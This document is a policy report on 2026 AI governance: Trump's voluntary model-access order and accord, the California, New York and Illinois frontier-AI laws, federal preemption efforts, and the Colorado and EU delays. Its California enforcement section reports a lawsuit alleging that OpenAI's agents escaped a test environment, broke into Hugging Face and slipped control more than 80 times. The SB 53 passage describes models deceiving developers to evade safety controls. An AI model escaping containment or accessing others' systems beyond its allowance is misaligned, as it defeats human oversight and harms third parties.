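The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

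The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos, the government would have had the model before the first 50 organizations did. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the order's terms.

The order sets no penalty for companies that refuse to take part and gives no agency the power to delay a release. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This stops officials from treating section 3 as permission to require a licence, but it doesn't affect any power they have under other laws. It is therefore narrower than an explicit prohibition, which is what the National Law Review calls it. Section 3(c) also doesn't mention reporting duties, so a later order could bring back duties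 like those in Biden's order without contradicting it.

The administration has also pressured AI companies by other means. By July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Shortly before Anthropic previewed Mythos, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Anthropic sued to overturn the label and that the case was still unresolved in June.

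It is unclear how free companies are to refuse. TechTarget (2026) raises this doubt about companies that work for federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. The government is also trying to use more of the companies' models. A national security memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

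*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes two other critics. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order is "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". They could both be right, because the public has no assurance that the government will test any particular model, and a company that depends on federal contracts may still feel that it can't refuse a test.

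### The draft that Trump withdrew

According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made the review mandatory. By May the administration had settled on a voluntary version with up to 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony.

Trump called off the signing hours beforehand. Lennett attributes this to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a lobbying firm, mentions only Sacks. Trump said publicly that he didn't want a "blocker" to the country's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a revised version in private.

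*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. Mondaq sees the cut from 90 days to 30 as the most significant change, and as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

It is hard to verify what a few people told the president overnight, and he may have had doubts already. Even if only Sacks objected, one former adviser was enough to stop an order on the day it was due to be signed. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build frontier models, so they had an interest in the result.

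Lobbyists also weaken statutes and agency rules, but doing so usually takes longer and leaves more of a record. A company that wanted to shorten the review period in a bill would have to persuade enough legislators. An agency that cut the period between its proposal and its final rule would normally have to explain why. Trump did not have to explain the changes to his order, and the public could compare the two versions only because someone leaked the first. Most of the draft survived the pressure, including the classified tests and the voluntary framework.

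### What agencies have done since June

The framework was due on August 1. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House still hadn't published it on September 10, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The order doesn't require publication. The framework is hard to judge while outsiders can't see what participating companies have agreed to do or how an agency would handle a dangerous result.

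The Treasury Department also had to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2, a group of agencies and companies that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury's 2027 budget request included none specifically for the clearinghouse. Congress could therefore weaken this part of the order by not funding it.

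Section 4 directed the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. In October, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a task force to coordinate the Justice Department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new task force absorbed one that the department had announced in January. If a later president revoked the order, only the instruction to prioritize these cases would end, because the laws against computer crime are statutes and would still apply.

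The task force may affect AI developers as well as hackers. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force will develop guidance on how prosecutors should assess a company's compliance measures. It also reports that Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said the Justice Department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

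### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical dangers. It must also make sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that problems get fixed.

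The accord covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409 and applies throughout a model's development, but it leaves companies to settle most of the details. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the commitments requires a company to publish them or send them to the government.

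On December 3 the White House announced target dates after meeting the companies. By December 31 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls should be ready by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the promises easier to check, but the White House can't enforce them.

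A company that broke the accord would face no fine or other legal penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The immediate consequences would be bad publicity and perhaps trouble with the White House.

Lying about compliance would be riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that advertised audits it had never commissioned could face a case under an existing statute. But the case would be about the false claim, so a company that openly announced it was giving up on audits would probably have little to fear from the commission.

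The accord is voluntary, so a company can stop following it at any time, and the next president can ignore it. But the next president can't cancel it by signing an order, because the companies made the promises themselves. The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the government in 2024 were also voluntary. They outlasted the revocation that ended the compulsory reporting duty, although the administration later renegotiated them.

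That precedent is a limited guide to the accord, because those agreements gave the two companies free help from government experts, whereas the accord commits its signatories to paying auditors who might find reasons to delay a product. The commitment will be tested most when an audit would delay one company's release while a competitor goes ahead. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Doing so would remove some of the temptation to break the commitment, because competitors would have to follow the same rules.

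### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline.

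The Force will review how the government currently learns about hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, and recommend improvements under existing legal powers. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risks. Vice President JD Vance is a member, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson is one of the vice chairs. Sacks, who helped stop the May draft, takes part from outside the government.

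Those existing powers could include section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting duty, provided Congress renews it beyond December 11. The Force could then recommend compulsory reports without a new law. This seems unlikely, since The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that Trump has rejected calls for new AI regulation.

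The Force places no duties on companies. Its work may end with the report, but the administration can extend that work or move it to an agency. Trump could also close the Force as easily as he announced it. Its recommendations would then matter only if an agency or Congress acted on them.

### The order renaming AI

Also on September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which led to the testing centre's third name. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports, but they don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or presidential orders, so Executive Order 14409 keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

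The order borrows its statutory definition from section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, according to the text reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Congress enacted the definition on January 1, 2021, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records, in a defence act passed over Trump's veto. Biden's 2023 order also used it.

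The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so for now a federal agency's email spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. Trump evidently meant the term for more advanced systems. He could choose the words his agencies use but couldn't rewrite the statute, so he gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

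Trump has even less control over people outside the government. He said he was banning the term "artificial intelligence" after The Wall Street Journal failed to adopt the new one, but most publications still use it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The next president could change the agencies' wording back in a day.

### How 2026 compares with 2023

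Both presidents used executive orders to deal with frontier models, but Trump's asks much less of companies.

| | Reporting duty of 2023 | Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, or the size of a computing cluster | Hacking ability, as judged by the NSA | A company's signature |
| Companies' part | Had to report on models, security and test results | May give up to 30 days of early access | Promised internal controls, outside audits and board review |
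| Legal basis | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The president's general authority; no specific statute named | None |
| Penalty for refusing | Fine of up to $10,000 | None | None |
| Next president | Could revoke it, and did | Can revoke it | Can ignore it |

Executive Order 14409 is on firmer legal ground than the reporting duty was, mainly because it gives instructions only to officials. Companies are free to decline its invitation, so they would have little basis for challenging it in court. The order also doesn't depend on the Defense Production Act, so it would remain in force if that act lapsed again.

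Confidentiality protection for companies is weaker, however. The Defense Production Act made the answers to the 2024 survey confidential. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to provide "appropriate" confidentiality and security when they receive a model, but it creates no rights that companies could enforce in court. A developer worried about leaks would have to rely on other laws or on whatever it negotiated under the framework. It would also be sharing a whole model, which is worth far more to a thief than survey answers.

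If Trump leaves the order in place, it will have lasted 963 days when the next president takes office on January 20, 2029, more than twice as long as Biden's order did. Revoking it would end the instructions to test models and to keep the framework open, but would not release any company from a legal duty. The NSA could probably keep testing models under its own powers if its new leaders wanted to.

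Two presidents who disagreed on almost all AI policy both decided that the government should learn about the most capable models before their public release. This suggests that the practice has broader support than either order, though perhaps only while officials are worried about AI-assisted hacking.

Voluntary access is least useful with companies that decline to take part. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. A president would need statutory authority to impose such tests, and section 705, which covers collecting information,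 would be a doubtful basis for blocking a release.

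## State laws that adopted the compute threshold: California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, less than a year after Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Like the order, the statute gives American AI developers legal duties that begin at 10^26 operations of training compute. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same threshold, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

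California legislators used the compute threshold in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, while Joe Biden's order was still in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Trump's later revocation of the order could not stop state legislators from copying the threshold.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company used 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a foundation model and another 0.3 × 10^26 to refine it, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it a frontier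 model.

Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or disclose them to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

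Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must send the emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company. These summaries are the closest requirement in force to the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never required.

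California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Biden's order listed much the same dangers, so California kept more of the order than its compute threshold.

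SB 53 leaves out two useful parts of the federal reporting duty. Developers don't have to tell California about planned training runs, and owners of large computing clusters don't have to report those clusters. But SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports, whereas their answers to the federal survey were confidential.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against large frontier developers, a hundred times the maximum under the Defense Production Act but only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue cutoff. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, although employees can sue over retaliation. A smaller company that trained a model above the compute threshold would also have duties under SB 53, but it could not be fined under that law for ignoring them because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

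### How California updates its definitions

Biden's order set an interim compute threshold that the commerce secretary could replace. SB 53 makes the threshold part of its definition of a frontier model, and no official can change it. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer and make recommendations. The California Legislature's floor analysis of *SB 53* (2025) describes these recommendations as guidance to the legislature on "refining the scope over time".

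When preparing its advice, the department must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them, which favours measures like compute over tests of a finished model. The department must also consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards.

The legislature can accept the advice, change it or do nothing. If it does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^26 however much the technology changes. Legislators knew the definitions might become too narrow. They wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

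This procedure prevents a governor who dislikes the threshold from changing it alone. It also means any correction has to pass the legislature, where companies can lobby against it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, according to the California State Assembly, although Anthropic supported it.

### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a narrower test, covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version dropped the cost test and adopted California's coverage.

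Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Much of the original text therefore lasted about three months and never applied to anyone. The two sides had agreed on the rewrite before the first version became law, so the quick change is weaker evidence that statutes are unstable than it might seem.

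The final act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to oversee the law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says this office can adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The office could probably use that power to decide what a report must contain. Agencies can't normally override a number in a statute by rule, so changing the threshold would probably take a new law.

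Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

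Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and begins on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised outside audits voluntarily, but from 2028 a large developer that skips its Illinois audit could be fined.

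| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
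| Changing the threshold | Department recommends, legislature decides | Probably a new law | Presumably a new law |

In Illinois, incident reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Because the three laws are similar, a company can write one framework and use most of it in all three states, which makes compliance cheaper. The similarity also makes the duties harder to remove. If California repealed SB 53, developers would still have to publish frameworks under the other two laws once those took effect. The three states are also in different federal appeals circuits, so an appeals court ruling against one law wouldn't bind the courts that hear challenges to the others. But judges in those courts could find the reasoning persuasive, and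 Congress could override all three laws with one statute.

### Enforcement in California

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force so far, and there appears to be no public record of a fine under it. California's main action against a frontier developer relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

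Bonta made two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so Bonta could also use a violation of SB 53 to support that claim. He alleges, for example, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes a large developer for not following its published framework.

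SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may be one reason to rely on older laws. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack that broke into another company's servers but injured nobody might not qualify.

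OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security. OpenAI had opposed California's 2024 bill.

The older laws also offer different remedies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. The fines are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, much less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. With two named defendants, Bonta would have to prove 200 violations by each to reach $1 million.

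OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

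Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies are complying with SB 53. Anyone can read a published framework, but the incident reports and quarterly summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the emergency office must publish anonymized annual reports on incidents, which should at least show whether companies are reporting anything.

### What Executive Order 14365 can do to a state law

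Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the commerce secretary 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should consider challenging, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

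The order could not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal statutes and the agency rules based on them override conflicting state laws, but a president's statement of policy does not unless Congress has granted that power. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the administration was relying on the president's own constitutional powers, so it had to work through the courts. The Commerce Department would refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department would sue, and a judge would have to grant an injunction. Until then, companies have to obey the state law.

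The order suggested several arguments for those lawsuits, including that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Frontier developers sell the same models everywhere, so a duty in California affects how they operate across the country. But the Supreme Court has allowed state laws with large effects elsewhere. In 2023 it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise almost all the pigs.

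The government could also argue that existing federal law displaces the state laws. It would need to find a conflicting federal statute or regulation, which is difficult because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models.

A free speech challenge may be more promising, since SB 53 makes companies publish documents. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. California could reply that a safety framework describes a company's own procedures and doesn't require the company to take a position on a controversial subject.

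The order also sought to use federal grants to discourage state AI laws. Agencies had to consider whether they could make some grants conditional on a state not passing an AI law that conflicted with the order. A state that already had such a law would have to agree not to enforce it while receiving the money. If California agreed, SB 53 would remain law, but developers could ignore it without being fined during that time. This approach is limited because agencies can attach only conditions allowed by the statutes authorizing their grants, and a state can refuse the money.

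Order 14365 is less durable than the laws it targets. If the next president revoked it, its instructions to sue and to review grants would end. A court judgment against SB 53 would remain, so the order's most lasting effect could come from a case the government wins before January 2029.

### The lawsuits so far

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026. By March it had filed no lawsuits, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

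The Justice Department instead joined cases that Elon Musk's company xAI had started. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, xAI sued Colorado in April over its law on discrimination by AI systems, and the department intervened. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July, although a federal proposal that month still singled it out. The repeal left little about the law for a court to decide.

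The department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. A federal judge was still considering xAI's request for an injunction on August 20, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Neither case tests a compute threshold or a duty to publish safety plans. The department doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

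The department may not have sued over SB 53 because no company has filed a suit for it to join, as companies did in Colorado and Minnesota. The largest frontier developers have little reason to challenge a law that Anthropic supported and OpenAI wants to strengthen. The government could still sue without them. The department's Super Intelligence Task Force has inherited the litigation task force's open matters, according to ExecutiveGov. The National Law Review reports that its duties include coordinating the department's "affirmative civil litigation" on AI, meaning suits the department itself brings.

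### How a White House letter helped stop Utah's bill

The administration had more success with a bill that hadn't yet become law. Utah's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. The substitute text, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), also protected whistleblowers. According to PYMNTS, the bill applied only to models trained at the highest compute thresholds and capped penalties at $1 million. A committee unanimously approved the bill, whose sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican and former Google executive.

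On February 12, 2026, the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. In it, the administration declared itself "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", without giving a legal objection or asking for changes. Order 14365 had told the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would leave state child-safety protections alone, but the White House opposed HB 286 even though it included child-protection plans.

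House Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). The memo's exact influence is uncertain because legislators may have had other doubts about the bill. But House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns, and the bill had faced no opposition in committee.

The White House needed much less from Utah than it would need from California, because Utah's leaders could stop HB 286 by not holding a vote, while California's legislature would have to pass a new law to repeal SB 53. Party also mattered, since Republicans control Utah's legislature and have reasons to stay on good terms with a Republican president. After the Utah memo, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the final version of the RAISE Act, and Illinois's Democratic governor,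 JB Pritzker, signed SB 315.

A group of Republican state legislators wrote a joint letter saying they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pushing Utah and other states to abandon such bills, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Schultz said Utah lawmakers would keep studying the legislation.

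## Laws changed before they applied: Colorado's AI Act and the EU's high-risk duties

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before anyone had enforced it. The European Union postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act in July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start. No single official could have cancelled either statute. Yet Colorado's act required less of companies in practice than Executive Order 14110, which made them answer a survey before Donald Trump revoked it.

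### What Colorado enacted

SB 24-205 dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk, so it had no compute threshold. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as hiring and lending. Its main duty, as summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers were expected to run a risk management programme, assess each system's likely impact and review it every year. Both groups had to tell the attorney general about discrimination within 90 days of learning of it.

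Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, and its duties were due to start 625 days later, on February 1, 2026. He signed "with reservations", warning of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). He also urged the sponsors to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect.

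### Two years of negotiation

A task force of legislators, business groups, civil liberties advocates and state officials failed to agree on changes to the act during the 2025 regular session. Polis then called a special session for that August, partly to try again. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, introduced a bill to replace it. A rival bill would have limited the act to decisions about employment or public safety and delayed it until August 2027, but the General Assembly did not pass it.

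After the talks failed again, Rodriguez cut everything from his bill except a new start date for the law of June 30, 2026, as Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025) reports. Education, business and technology groups welcomed the extra time but still wanted the law changed. The bill now only delayed the law by five months, but it kept its original title, as Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) shows. It passed the Senate on August 25 and the House the next day, and Polis signed it on August 28.

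Polis convened another working group that autumn, and it published a proposal on March 17, 2026. xAI sued in April, and the Justice Department backed the company, arguing that the 2024 act compelled companies to speak and to consider race and sex, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). Rodriguez introduced a new bill, SB 26-189, on May 1. Both chambers had passed it by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

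The rewrite was under way before xAI sued, though the lawsuit probably added urgency. The working group had published its proposal three weeks earlier, and Polis had been asking for changes for two years. Technology companies had warned that the 2024 act would drive firms out of Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). Even Rodriguez had come to see the act as "pretty aggressive", telling CBS News (2026) that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

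### What survived in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and re-enacts the entire main part of the 2024 act. It keeps most of the rights that individuals could use after a decision but drops most of companies' duties to prevent bad decisions.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
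| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Telling people that they are interacting with AI | Any system meant to interact with consumers | Only systems that materially influence an important decision |
| Explaining an adverse decision | Required | Kept, with less detail |
| Letting people correct their personal data | Required | Kept |
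| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Developers' documentation for deployers | Required | Kept, with less detail |

A company may now refuse to have a person recheck a rejected application because it would cost too much, even if it could easily arrange the review. Companies also get 60 days to fix most violations before the attorney general can sue, under a provision that expires in 2030.

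The new act confirms that developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, but the person harmed has to discover the discrimination first. The impact assessments were supposed to catch it earlier. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

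Taft describes the 2024 act as never having taken effect, but read literally, the legislation brought its duties into force on June 30, 2026, for 185 days. Section 5 of SB 26-189 delays nearly all of the new act, apparently including its repeal of the 2024 act, until January 1, 2027, and nothing in it moves the old start date. This makes little practical difference, because only the attorney general could enforce the duties, and Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). On this reading, the text of the 2024 act will have lasted 959 days, more than twice as long as Executive Order 14110.

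The replacement will also start without any enforcement. On April 27, Weiser and xAI obtained a court order that pauses the case until the state finishes its rules. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) then gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction. It bars Weiser from pursuing any violation of either the original law or its replacement that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. A company that ignores the new law in January 2027 will therefore probably never face a state penalty for it. The judge approved the order because both sides had agreed to it, and has not ruled on whether either law is constitutional.

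### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act, officially a "regulation", is a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. It has been in force since August 1, 2024, and its duties start in stages. Those for high-risk systems include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and providing for human oversight.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
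|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, credit or policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys or lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties on November 19, 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reason was that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The standards turn the act's broad requirements into specifications that a company can test against. Without them, a company knows that its hiring software must be accurate, but not how accurate or how to prove it. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the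 commissioner in charge, as saying that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules".

The other reason was cost. The Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive, and American and European technology firms had lobbied for lighter rules. The final law also reduces paperwork for companies with up to 750 employees, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. The article quotes no one defending the old timetable, and the lawyer it cites, Joerg Heidrich, thought the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet.

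Parliament approved the delay on June 16, 2026, and the Council on June 29. The delay entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). If publication had come a week later, the original duties would have started to apply.

Much of the AI Act took effect on schedule. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine those developers on August 2, 2026, as planned. The duty to disclose deepfakes began the same day, although providers of generative systems already on sale got until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. The negotiators also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

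The law also narrowed the act in places. It moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped.
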